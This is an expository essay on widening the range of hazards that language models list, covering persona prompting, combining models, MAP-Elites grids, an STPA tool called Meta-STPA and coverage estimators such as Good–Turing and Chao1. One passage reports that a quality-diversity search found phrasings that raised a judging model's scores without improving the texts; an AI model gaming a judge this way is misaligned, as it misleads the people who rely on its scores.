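Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a described person or expert. For example, *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) combined five two-valued personality traits into 32 profiles, added one profile to each prompt, and told the model to let it influence the creative choice, style and framing of the idea. Style and framing concern presentation, so such a prompt could change how an answer sounds more than what it proposes.

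The choice of personas also matters, because ten personas who are all inventive engineers are likely to produce overlapping ideas. Moon (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, tries to make the personas in a set differ from one another, either by selecting from existing descriptions or by generating new ones. In a task about unusual uses for objects, an evolutionary method that generates new personas over successive rounds raised the diversity of answers by 78.8% over a prompt with no persona. Originality rose by 26.1%, and 98.5% of the answers were still valid. Adding these personas to a prompt already tuned for creativity raised the diversity of its answers by 18.6%.

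Moon's percentages show that a well-spread set of personas works better than no personas. A team that plans to use personas instead of interviews needs to know how close the answers come to those of different people, and the percentages don't measure that.

### Writers and their simulated doubles

The most direct comparison comes from a preprint, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026). Dong and Yakura recruited 644 people online. About half were native English speakers, and the others had 34 native languages among them. Each person wrote metaphors for four experiences, including the most boring class they had sat through and the most disgusting thing they had eaten or drunk. Each answer began with "It feels like", followed by a metaphor and a short explanation.

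Some writers had no AI. Others received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing and could use, change or ignore them. The rest wrote their own metaphor first and received suggestions only for the explanation. The survey ended a session if a writer switched browser tabs twice, which makes the human answers more credible than those that Schaeffer and colleagues had to discard.

Like Doshi and Hauser, Dong and Yakura compared each text with the average vector of the others in its pool, so a higher score means less diversity. Writers who received metaphors from AI produced a clearly narrower pool than writers without AI. Writers who received help only with explanations did not when metaphors alone were compared, but their pool was also narrower when the comparison included the explanations. This help therefore seems to have made the wording more alike and left the ideas varied.

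Non-native speakers produced a more varied pool than native speakers (average similarity 0.398 versus 0.421). When GPT-4o supplied the metaphors, there was no significant gap between the groups. The change in the gap was not significant either, so the evidence that AI removed the non-native speakers' advantage is weak.

The method that narrowed the range of ideas also earned higher scores from independent raters, which gave the writers a reason to prefer it. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI-supplied ideas raised scores for fit and explanation by 3 to 4 points in both language groups. They raised scores for novelty and surprise by about 5 points for native speakers but had no detectable effect on those scores for non-native speakers.

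Dong and Yakura then tried to simulate the same population. They wrote a persona for each participant based on their age, gender, ethnicity, native language, education, income, social standing, politics and experience with AI. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b each completed the four tasks as every persona. In another version, if a participant had used their native language with the AI, the model responded as their persona in that language and then translated the result. The table gives the scores, some of which are derived from the differences that Dong and Yakura report.

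| Pool | Similarity to the rest of the pool (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|
| People without AI | about 0.41 |
| People with AI help on explanations | about 0.42 |
| People with AI-supplied metaphors | 0.457 |
| Claude personas, native languages | 0.528 |
| Claude personas, English | 0.559 |
| Qwen personas, English | 0.568 |
| GPT-4o mini personas, native languages | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o mini personas, English | 0.698 |

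Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, even the one from people who used GPT-4o's ideas. The most diverse English-language simulation, Claude's, had 75.3% of the human-only pool's diversity. That figure matches the table if diversity is one minus similarity. On the same measure, the native-language version had about 80%.

Finally, Dong and Yakura varied the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 for GPT-4o mini and Qwen, while Claude's maximum was 1.0. Similarity fell to about 0.50 and then levelled off, still 0.04 above the least diverse human pool. Only GPT-4o mini at 2.0 fell below that level, but 14.3% of its words were gibberish and more than a quarter of its answers broke the required format.

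The personas did much worse than people in this comparison, which the hivemind studies didn't include. Dong and Yakura did not test a prompt without a persona, so the result doesn't show that personas are useless. Their personas also matched a real sample of writers, two-thirds of whom were white and whose average age was 36, whereas Moon chose personas for their differences. The simulations were not part of the preregistered plan, and the researchers caution that the gap may not hold for longer or more complex tasks.

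In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used no personas but had models reason in one of 15 languages and answer in English. Pooling answers from several languages gave more diversity than sampling repeatedly in one. Dropping one language made little difference, but dropping several reduced diversity substantially. A hazard team could try this with little effort, but it would need to check whether the added variety consisted of new hazards.

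### What a described background leaves out

One of Dong and Yakura's prompts describes a 31-year-old white man with a graduate degree, an income of $30,000 to $39,999 and a social standing of 4 out of 10. It then asks for a metaphor about the most disgusting thing he ever ate or drank. A real man who fits that description would remember a particular meal, but the prompt doesn't mention one, so the model has to invent a likely one. The same meal may seem likely for hundreds of other personas.

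*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* explains this by knowledge partitioning. Different people know different things, so their ideas differ without any effort, but all of one model's personas draw on the same learned knowledge. A persona can make some of that knowledge more likely to come up, but it can't add any or make the model forget what the described person wouldn't know. The framework predicts that ordinary people with varied backgrounds make better personas than a series of "creative" ones, because their descriptions draw on more distinct parts of the model's knowledge.

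For the hospital assistant, a pharmacist persona would probably make drug interactions more likely to appear, because pharmacists write about them. It would not supply the fact that this hospital's night pharmacist covers two sites and often skips the second check of a discharge letter. The same limit applies to any team that simulates experts, for example to estimate cyber risk.

Metaphors about personal memories may be an unusually hard test for personas. Many hazards appear in published incident reports and standards, so a persona that directs the model to the right literature could help more with a hazard list than with a metaphor about a bad meal. Coverage is likely to be worst for hazards that depend on local practice, which few people write down.

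Users can supply the missing knowledge. In Terwiesch and colleagues' tests, one particularly successful method had people identify unmet needs and an AI agent propose products to meet them. The hospital team could collect near-misses and workarounds from staff, then ask the model what else each could lead to. The prompt would then include facts about the hospital that can't be inferred from a job title.

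### Adding models from other developers

Assigning personas changes only the prompt. A different model has different training, so it could give a team ideas that the first model would be unlikely to produce with any prompt. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that it would be "equally foolish not to try five models".

Schaeffer and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of what this adds. When every model contributes the same number of answers, Rao's quadratic entropy splits into two parts:

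total = average within one model + differences between models' average answers

With the plain metaphor prompt, the total for fifteen models was 0.341 and the average within one model was 0.191. The difference of 0.150 is 44% of the total, and this difference would have been close to zero if all fifteen models had drawn from the same distribution.

Some of that 44% comes from style and format, since a few of the models answered with lists of metaphors to choose from. The fifteen models together still produced an effective number of only 3.34 ideas per topic. Rewording also did little to separate the models. Four of the five rewordings made their average answers slightly more similar in direction, although another measure showed a modest rise in variety between the models.

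Terwiesch and colleagues found that pooling product ideas from different developers' models increased diversity. They also found that newer models gave more varied ideas than older ones, though less varied than people's. Parikh found no clear trend of this kind in one-word answers, so upgrading may not widen a team's list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that no model was consistently best, so a team cannot rely on one model to give the most varied answers every time. The paper trains a router, a program that chooses a model for each prompt.

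Dong and Yakura are more pessimistic. They argue that spreading users across developers doesn't restore diversity, because different models give similar answers and because each of the three models they tested was less diverse than every human pool. The second reason is weak. Three narrow pools can form a wide one if they contain different ideas, and Dong and Yakura's evidence doesn't include a score for the three models combined.

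How the models work together can also matter. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), models took turns adding scientific ideas to a chain, and each saw everything that earlier models had written. One version used the five best models, and another used the best model from each of five developers. The researchers concluded that using models from different developers was not enough, because the models also had to be capable. That conclusion applies to a chain, where a poor idea can mislead the next model. If a hazard team prompts each model separately and reviews the results, a weak model adds reading time but can't remove a hazard that another model found.

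How much combining models improves coverage depends on whether they omit different hazards. Suppose the hospital assistant has 20 relevant hazards and each of three models lists 10. If their omissions are independent, each hazard has a 0.5³, or one in eight, chance of being missed by all three, so the combined list should cover about 17 or 18. If all three list the same 8 and each adds two different ones, the combined list covers 14. Models trained on the same text or on one another's output are likely to be closer to the second case. Parikh's census also suggests this, since models that avoided the usual answer often gave the same next one.

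A team can test whether combining models helps on its own system by asking one model for 100 hazards and five models for 20 each, then merging duplicates and counting the relevant hazards in each set. It should also note which hazards only one model named. If the fourth and fifth models add no hazards that the others missed, a sixth probably won't help much, and the team would do better to spend the time talking to the night pharmacist.

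## Quality-diversity search and systematic grids

Rewording a prompt or adding a model can make a new idea more likely, but it doesn't show which kinds of idea are still missing. To find these gaps, a team can set up a grid of categories in advance, sort every idea into it and see which categories are empty. Quality-diversity search fills such a grid by keeping the best solution found in each category instead of one best solution overall. Safety engineers do something similar when they go through a system's parts and ask how each could fail.

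### How MAP-Elites works

A widely used method of this kind is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. One of their examples is robot design. An ordinary search returns the fastest robot it finds. MAP-Elites returns the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight, in these steps:

1. The user chooses a score, such as speed, and a few descriptive axes, such as height and weight.
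2. The user divides each axis into ranges, which together form a grid of cells.
3. The program generates some random designs, measures them and puts each in the cell that matches its height and weight.
4. The program picks a filled cell at random and makes a slightly changed copy of the design in it.
5. It measures the copy and finds the matching cell. The copy goes in if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the design already there, which the program then discards.
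6. The program repeats steps 4 and 5 until it runs out of time or reaches a target.

A design competes only with others in its own cell, so a slow, heavy robot survives if no other heavy robot is faster. A changed copy of a design may belong in a different cell from its parent. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four successful designs in a test with small neural networks, they found that the lines of descent often crossed many regions of the grid. A mediocre design in one cell can therefore lead to a good one in another.

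In the same test, MAP-Elites filled more cells than random sampling, a search for performance alone or an older diversity method did. Mouret and Clune, who present these results as preliminary, suggest that random designs may cluster in the middle of a grid, while MAP-Elites can work outwards from one filled cell to the next.

In quality-diversity search, a cell can stay empty because no design fits it or because the search failed to find one. An empty cell in a hazard grid has the same two explanations, and someone who knows the system has to decide which one applies.

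### A language model as writer and judge

Writing a formula for whether a story is good or frightening is much harder than measuring a robot's weight. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used language models both to write texts and to judge them. Their program puts a few texts from the grid into a prompt, and a model writes another. A judging model then answers yes or no to a question about the new text's quality, and the program calculates a score from the probabilities of the two answers. The program uses a similar question, such as whether an opinion is positive or negative, to choose the text's cell in the grid.

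The tasks were opinions about eating vegetables and short stories about a spy and a politician. The opinions had one axis, from negative to positive. The stories had an axis from romance to horror, one from a happy to a tragic ending, or both. Each method produced 2,000 texts per run, in five runs. Four simpler methods served as baselines:

- sampling repeatedly from a prompt with three hand-written examples
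- doing the same with the examples in a different order each time
- drawing the examples from a growing collection of everything the model had written
- drawing them from the 100 highest-scoring texts

Bradley and colleagues compared the methods by adding up the best quality score in each filled cell. A high total requires good texts in many cells. The grid search had a significantly higher total than each of the four baselines on every task.

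People rated the two methods much more closely. Six annotators, all co-authors or colleagues, rated samples of five texts without knowing which method had produced them. On a human version of the total, the grid search scored 0.772 and the plain prompt with three examples scored 0.767. The plain prompt's texts got a higher average quality rating, 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9. Samples of five can't show how many of 20 or 100 cells a method filled, so this result doesn't refute the larger difference, but the evidence for a large advantage comes mostly from the judging model.

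For poems, Bradley and colleagues used GPT-4 as both writer and judge. The grid had five forms, such as haiku and ballad, and five tones, such as dark and romantic. At each step, GPT-4 rewrote an existing poem in a different form and tone, then rated the result from 1 to 10. After 200 steps, the ratings across the grid totaled 130 out of a possible 250. Writing 200 poems without this guidance gave 76, and rewriting the same starting poem each time gave 99. The grid search still left some cells empty, including some for limericks.

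Later researchers have used the approach on other problems:

- *MadEvolve* (2026), a system that improves algorithms for cosmology, uses quality-diversity search and describes it as a core part of AlphaEvolve, an earlier system in which language models rewrite programs.
- *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to produce varied problems for training language models.
- In *Diverse Prompts* (2025), MAP-Elites covered more than 60% of a grid of prompt designs with good entries in 21 of 28 runs, while random search did so in 6.

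Researchers also apply quality-diversity search to automated safety testing of language models, as in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025).

### Asking for each cell directly

The search may be unnecessary when a writer can ask directly for an idea in a particular cell. Bradley and colleagues tried asking GPT-4 for a good poem in a randomly chosen form and tone. This did about as well as the best version of their search, which also specified a form and tone. With an older version of GPT-4, the search did better than asking directly. Mouret and Clune had noted in 2015 that if a program can move directly from one cell to the next, it can go through them all and doesn't need MAP-Elites. Robot designers usually can't do this because they learn how a design behaves only by testing it, but a person who wants a hazard involving bus passengers can ask for one.

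Direct requests also take less effort than MAP-Elites, which needs "numerous fitness evaluations" (Mouret, 2018, *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*). Many MAP-Elites attempts land in cells that are already full. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), 30 candidates typically filled 15 to 20 cells, so a third to a half of them added no new cell.

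A model can also write the categories. In *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, Farmer (2026) had one model write 1,000 recipes in each of three ways. The table also gives figures for 168 human-written recipes from a website.

| Method | Semantic coverage | Average distance between two recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate requests that differed only in a meaningless code | 13.1% | 0.335 |
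| One recipe at a time, with a list of earlier titles to avoid | 35.1% | 0.441 |
| 100 themes first, then ten recipes for each | 47.0% | 0.564 |
| Recipes by people | not compared | 0.671 |

Distance here is one minus embedding similarity. Writing the themes first worked better than showing the model its earlier titles, the method many users would probably start with. Farmer set the temperature to 0, which put the separate requests at a disadvantage. He also did not judge the recipes' quality, and he tested only one model on one kind of task. If a hazard team used this method, the list would lack every entry under any theme missing from the first answer, so people should check the themes before the model writes anything else.

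### Thirty free answers on a grid

None of these experiments involved hazards, but an invented example shows what a grid could add. Suppose a town plans to use translation software in six public services. The town asks a model for 30 hazards without suggesting categories, then sorts the answers by who or what starts the harm and which service it affects. The table gives the number of answers in each cell.

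| Starts with | Clinics | Schools | Buses | Housing | Libraries | Parks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Front-line staff | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Managers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppliers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residents | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 30 answers fill only 10 of the 30 cells. Someone reading them as a list would see many sensible entries about mistranslated medical advice and school letters, and might not notice that managers, libraries and parks never appear.

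The town can now ask the model about each empty cell. For managers and housing, the model might suggest that a manager dismisses the human interpreters once the software arrives, so tenants with complicated cases have nobody to call. For the software and parks, it might suggest a mistranslated warning about thin ice on a pond. This hazard could kill someone, even though parks looked like the least important column. Other cells may contain nothing worth listing, and the town can write down why.

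Naming a cell, such as parks, sets the topic of an answer more directly than persona prompting does, because a model answering as a park keeper can still talk about clinics.

The town should not copy the MAP-Elites rule of keeping one entry per cell. The nine entries about software in clinics might include a wrong dose and a wrong appointment date, which need different precautions, and the rule would discard one of them.

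The word "coverage" can also mislead here, because Mouret and Clune use it for the share of fillable cells that contain a solution. If the town has 60 relevant hazards, two in each cell, a grid with one relevant hazard in every cell has full coverage in their sense but includes only half of the hazards.

### A slot for every way an action can fail

Safety engineers can derive the categories from the system itself. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that an earlier proposal wanted AI developers to borrow, starts from the idea that many accidents happen when parts that work as designed interact badly. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and which actions each controller can take. For every action, they consider four types of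 failure:

- The controller doesn't take the action when it is needed.
- The controller takes it in a way or situation that makes it unsafe.
- The controller takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

In STPA, the results are called unsafe control actions, which are hazards in the broader sense used here. Suppose a doctor approves the discharge letters that the hospital assistant drafts. The doctor might never approve a letter, approve one with a wrong dose, or approve one before the last test result arrives. The fourth type doesn't really apply, because approval is a single click. For each unsafe action, the engineers write a constraint, a requirement meant to prevent it.

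Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built Meta-STPA, a tool in which a language model does hazard analysis. The model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and failure type, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. If the model skips a failure type, it leaves a visible gap, which it wouldn't in a plain list.

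The software then creates a slot for a constraint on each unsafe action and checks the finished analysis for faults such as vague wording and unverified safety standards. If it finds errors, it blocks the PDF and email versions unless an engineer gives a written reason to release them. The engineer can always read the faulty draft.

### Five models with the same instructions

Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool with models from five vendors on three systems: automatic emergency braking for cars, a medical infusion pump and automatic landing for drones. Every model had the same settings and written rules. The table gives averages per system. Its third column is the number of slots divided by four, the number of failure types.

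| Model | Slots | Control actions | Constraints | Themes found, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 182.7 | 45.7 | 177.3 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101.3 | 25.3 | 98.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.7 | 22.7 | 80.3 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7 | 15.7 | 59.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3 | 11.3 | 35.3 | 5.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4 produced about four times as many slots as GPT-4o. The software made sure that each model dealt with every slot, but it did not check the model-written control structure that determined how many slots there were. GPT-4o described only about 11 control actions per system, so its analysis was complete only for a much smaller description of the system. If a model leaves the night pharmacist out of the hospital's control structure, the software creates no slots for the pharmacist's actions, and the finished analysis has no visible gap.

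The larger analyses are not necessarily better, because a model can divide one action into several and fill four slots for each. The themes don't show which analyses are better either. They come from a keyword search for signs of good practice, such as stating confidence or covering all four failure types, and don't measure the share of relevant hazards found. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no safety engineers have scored the analyses, so the study can't show coverage. Benchmarks of threat elicitation try to show it by using an expert reference list.

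When Tetteh and colleagues reran four models with different random seeds, the number of slots varied little. The standard deviation was at most 12% of the average in 11 of 12 model-system combinations, and Gemini gave identical counts each time. A team that used only GPT-4o would therefore probably get a short analysis on every run and might be reassured by the consistency.

### When the tool analyses itself

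Tetteh and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what could go wrong with the tool. They applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools in general and derived eight principles for governing them, such as recording every call to a model and treating system descriptions as untrusted input. They then had models analyse a description of Meta-STPA and searched the results for signs of those principles.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together raised all eight principles, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini raised three, so the slots did not make up for a weaker model. The two Claude models also raised all eight when they analysed a separately written code-review tool whose description omitted several of the principles. In another comparison on Meta-STPA, four models combined found no more of the 21 themes or eight principles than Claude Sonnet 4 found alone. They could still have added individual hazards,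 since a theme counts once however many hazards fall under it.

The content of the description also mattered. The shortest version (66 words) left out the step in which several models vote, and the resulting analysis did not include the principle about voting. The longest version (490 words) led to all eight principles. But a 227-word version led to only three, fewer than the shortest version's four, so length alone doesn't explain the results.

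The written rules had mixed effects. With no rules, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together produced an average of about 143 slots per analysis of the tool over three repeats, compared with 97 under the full set. A separate test used 20 requests designed to lead a model into errors such as inventing a safety standard or dropping a failure type. Rules written for STPA raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general list of principles about being helpful and honest made almost no difference. Rules can therefore make entries more careful without making the list longer. In an early result, stronger rules also brought out more of the eight principles, but this effect disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

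Merging several models' lists was also difficult. An early version of the tool compared entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement when models used different names for the same controller. The current version matches entries that share enough words, but it still misses many with the same meaning and different wording. Matching by embedding similarity added 43 to 61 percentage points to the match rate, and Tetteh and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit that a matcher used in practice should approach.

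### Hazards that lie on no axis

A grid directs attention only to the differences its axes describe. Bradley and colleagues saw this when they sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero. Many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, even though readers would care about that.

Each cell in the town's grid concerns one service. If the clinic and the school translated the same medical instruction differently, a child's parents could follow the wrong version. The town could file this hazard under clinics or schools, but no cell would prompt anyone to think of it. The grid also has no axis for time, so it doesn't prompt anyone to ask what happens after five years, when staff may have lost the habit of checking translations.

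The town could add axes, but each one multiplies the number of cells. Four time periods would turn 30 cells into 120, and three levels of severity would turn those into 360. It would often be less work to make a second small grid with different axes, such as pairs of services or stages in the software's life, and compare the two lists.

### Learning the axes

Several methods avoid fixing the axes by hand. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) describes an existing method, AURORA, which learns a compact description of solutions from data and uses it in place of hand-written axes. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) mentions, in its survey of earlier work, a method that uses human feedback to infer what counts as different. A hazard team could do something similar by having staff group sample entries and explain how the groups differ.

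Axes learned from existing entries can miss whatever those entries leave out. If none of the town's 30 answers mentions managers, a program cannot learn from them that managers matter. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) makes this criticism of methods that compress solutions the search has already produced. Its own method has no axes. A program uses embeddings to compare each new solution with the most similar one in its collection, and if the two are too close, it keeps only the better one. The model can then vary its solutions in ways that nobody listed. But a collection without axes has no empty cells, so a hazard team could not use them to find gaps.

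Such a collection can also keep growing without becoming broader. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which searches for varied recommendations, a language model decides whether each new entry is different enough to keep. The collection kept growing, but its average diversity changed little after about the first 100 attempts. According to the paper, this is probably because later entries were distinct but fell within the range that earlier ones already spanned. A hazard team would still want such entries, but a growing total doesn't show that the team is finding new kinds of hazard.

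Another option is to try many axes. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) notes that choosing the axes, the score and the test for success normally takes expert input, and describes sampling many candidates instead. Bradley and colleagues suggest asking a language model which differences people would care about. The answers could remind a team of a forgotten axis, but the model may give everyone the same familiar axes, so the repetition could move from the entries to the categories.

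### Full cells and weak entries

A model that must fill every cell will usually write something in each one. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the Meta-STPA tool, it filled all 156 slots and marked none as not applicable. A reviewer should be suspicious of this, because single-step actions such as the doctor's click can't easily stop too soon, although every action in that system may be able to fail in all four ways. For the three physical systems, the gap between slots and constraints suggests that GPT-4o marked about a fifth of its slots as not applicable.

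Having a model score the entries would remove some of the weak ones, but the search can also favor entries that the model overrates. Bradley and colleagues found that the judging model's ratings broadly agreed with people's, except among the texts it scored highest, where the relationship disappeared. They suspect that the search had found phrasings that raised the model's scores without improving the texts. When they started the search without hand-written examples, the total based on the model's ratings stayed about the same, but the total based on human ratings fell from 0.772 to 0.383.

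For hazards, the judge could make the opposite error and give a low score to an entry that is unfamiliar but correct. If the judge and the writer had the same training, both would tend to favour the same well-known dangers. Bradley and colleagues propose using several different models as judges, in the hope that they have unrelated blind spots. *DEI* (2026) raises the same concern about writers, since searches that run many copies of one model get their variety only from random sampling. Mixing models should help with both problems, but less if the models learned from the same data.

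Judges of this kind also score only the entries they are given. If a model left the night pharmacist out of the control structure, it is not particularly likely to detect the omission when it reviews the finished slots. In its interactive mode, Meta-STPA lets an engineer add to the model's work after every step. Additions are probably most valuable just before the software creates the slots, because one added controller with three actions produces twelve new questions.

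## How repetition turns into missed hazards

A repetitive hazard list wastes reading time, but it can still be complete if the team collects enough answers. How much it misses depends on how likely the model is to name each hazard and how many times the team asks. This relation is simple to calculate, and statisticians who count animals or patients have ways to estimate what a sample has missed. The studies below counted things such as product ideas, research ideas and diseases, so applying their results to hazard lists is an inference.

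### Coverage after n answers

Let pₕ be the chance that one answer names hazard h. If the team collects n answers in fresh conversations, each is an independent draw, so the chance that all of them omit the hazard is (1 − pₕ)ⁿ. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one answer names it. Expected coverage is the average of that chance over all H relevant hazards:

expected coverage = (1/H) × Σₕ [1 − (1 − pₕ)ⁿ]

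*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses the same formula for the share of test problems that a language model solves at least once in repeated attempts. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, points out that the items don't have to turn up independently. A team can therefore use the formula when each answer is a list of ten hazards, with pₕ as the chance that a list includes hazard h.

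Suppose again that the hospital assistant has 20 relevant hazards, and that each answer names exactly one. If every hazard has a chance of 0.05, 60 answers should include about 19 of them. Now suppose that five well-known hazards, such as a wrong dose, have a chance of 0.16 each, ten less familiar ones have 0.019 and five obscure ones have 0.002. The expected number of hazards in 60 answers is then

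5 × (1 − 0.84⁶⁰) + 10 × (1 − 0.981⁶⁰) + 5 × (1 − 0.998⁶⁰) ≈ 5.0 + 6.8 + 0.6 = 12.4

This is a coverage of 62%. With 600 answers, the team should find about 18.5 hazards.

The average chance is 0.05 in both cases, so at 60 answers the unevenness alone makes the team miss nearly seven more hazards. The effective number of hazards falls from 20 to about 10. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that, for any given average chance, expected coverage is highest when all the chances are equal.

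The share of missed hazards can fall much more slowly than in this example if many hazards have a close-to-zero chance of appearing in an answer. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the probability of failing any one problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average over a set of problems may shrink only as a power of the number of attempts. If the share of missed hazards fell in proportion to 1/√n, halving it would take four times as many answers.

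### Rare hazards and unreachable ones

If the team continues long enough, it will find a hazard with a chance of 0.002, but it will never find one with no chance. The table compares the two cases above with a third, in which the five obscure hazards have no chance and the ten less familiar ones have a chance of 0.02 each.

| Answers | Found if all 20 are equally likely | Found if five are rare | Found if five are unreachable |
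|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19.1 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| 600 | 20.0 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| 6,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |

Coverage rises towards 1 minus the share of hazards that have no chance of appearing, a limit of 75% in the last column. Without top-p sampling, few answers have a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a billion has the same effect in practice.

A team can't tell from its answers which case it is in, because the last two columns are almost the same at 60 answers. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves more generally that no fixed number of attempts can distinguish an impossible outcome from a sufficiently rare one.

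Measuring how repetitive the answers are isn't enough to predict coverage either. The same paper constructs two cases with the same average success rate per attempt (10%) and the same correlation between attempts at the same task (0.1). Coverage approaches 100% in the case where every task has some chance of success, but stops at about 53% in the case where nearly half the tasks have none.

Whether a hazard is reachable depends on the prompt as well as the model. Suppose the hospital team collects 60 answers, then tells the model to leave out the five well-known hazards. If the model obeys and the relative chances of the other hazards stay the same, 60 more answers should bring the total to about 17.6 hazards, compared with 15.1 after another 60 answers to the original prompt.

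*Nova* (2024) suggests that a better procedure can have a large effect. Its system repeatedly planned literature searches to make its research ideas more varied, and it produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as a version without the planning. When no prompt produces the missing idea, it has to come from another source. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), an unrelated mathematical study of how AI systems make discoveries, includes expert guidance and human-written ideas among the ways to extend what a system can reach.

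### Distinct ideas in long runs

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were not duplicates, and the running total of non-duplicates levelled off as the model generated more ideas.

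The method probably exaggerates the repetition. An idea counted as new only if it differed from every earlier one, so each idea late in the run was compared with thousands of others. Suppose that one in a thousand comparisons between different ideas scores above 0.8 by chance. If the comparisons were independent, a new idea would have an 86% chance of being counted as a duplicate after 2,000 others. Some of the levelling-off could therefore come from the 0.8 cut-off.

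*Prompting Diverse Ideas* used the same cut-off with a different embedding model and got a very different result. It estimated that GPT-4 could produce about 3,700 distinct product ideas with a basic prompt and 4,700 with chain-of-thought prompting. These figures are extrapolations from runs of about 1,200 ideas, in which the model had access to all its earlier suggestions. The paper cautions that the figures estimate how many ideas one technique can find, not how many exist.

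Newer counts also show that repeated runs add fewer new answers in some tasks but not others. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), four models solved 20 maths problems in 144 distinct ways. A second run added 23 more and a third added 10. Only two of these additions were valid methods missing from the study's reference list of known solutions.

Terwiesch and colleagues compared product ideas from GPT-4o with 200 human ideas, measuring the distance (one minus embedding similarity) from each human idea to the closest AI idea. As the number of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, and the distance for the human idea that was hardest to match fell from 0.762 to 0.711. These gains were small, but they did not level off. An average distance of 0.478 means a similarity of about 0.52, far below the 0.8 that *Prompting Diverse Ideas* required for a match, so many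 of the human ideas may still have had no real equivalent among the thousand.

### Estimating what one pool has missed

A team without a reference list can still learn something from how often each hazard appears. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, grew out of work with Alan Turing on wartime code breaking, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). If f₁ is the number of ideas that appear exactly once in n answers, then

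chance that the next answer is new ≈ f₁/n

The reason is short. Hazard h appears exactly once in n answers with probability n × pₕ × (1 − pₕ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n leaves pₕ × (1 − pₕ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that n − 1 answers omit the hazard and the next one names it. Adding this up over all hazards gives the chance that an answer is new after n − 1 others. (Strictly, the estimate is one answer behind, which hardly matters in a long run.)

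Suppose the hospital team's 60 answers contain 12 hazards, of which four appear once and two appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate is 4/60, so about 7% of further answers should contain a new hazard. But the team is still missing 8 of the 20 hazards, or 40%. Both figures can be right because the missing hazards rarely appear in the model's answers. A low Good–Turing estimate is therefore a good reason to stop using the same prompt, even though the list may still be incomplete.

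The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum for the total number of ideas. If S is the number of different ideas found and f₂ is the number that appear exactly twice, then

estimated minimum total = S + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

For the hospital team, the formula gives 12 + 16/4 = 16. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains why the formula uses only rare items to estimate the number missed. Common species turn up in any sample, so they provide almost no information about undetected species. The result is a minimum because a forest could contain any number of extremely rare species without changing the counts.

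Both estimates depend on correct counts of rare items. In microbiology, a machine can misread a gene and the error can look like a new species, just as a new wording in a hazard list can look like a new hazard. If the hospital team mistakes three rewordings of the wrong-dose hazard for separate hazards that each appear once, S rises to 15 and f₁ to 7. Chao1 then gives about 27, above the true total of 20. Merging entries too freely has the opposite effect and makes a list look complete too soon.

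Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, tested a refined version of Good–Turing on lists they could check. In one test, they asked models 3,000 times to name 50 human diseases. They removed invented diseases and merged synonyms using the Disease Ontology, a database of 11,872 diseases, then estimated how many more diseases each model would name if they kept asking.

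GPT-4o named 589 different diseases, and its estimated total was 1,096. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, named 763, and its estimated total was no higher. That estimate may have been accurate for that model and prompt, but the list covered only about 6% of the diseases in the database.

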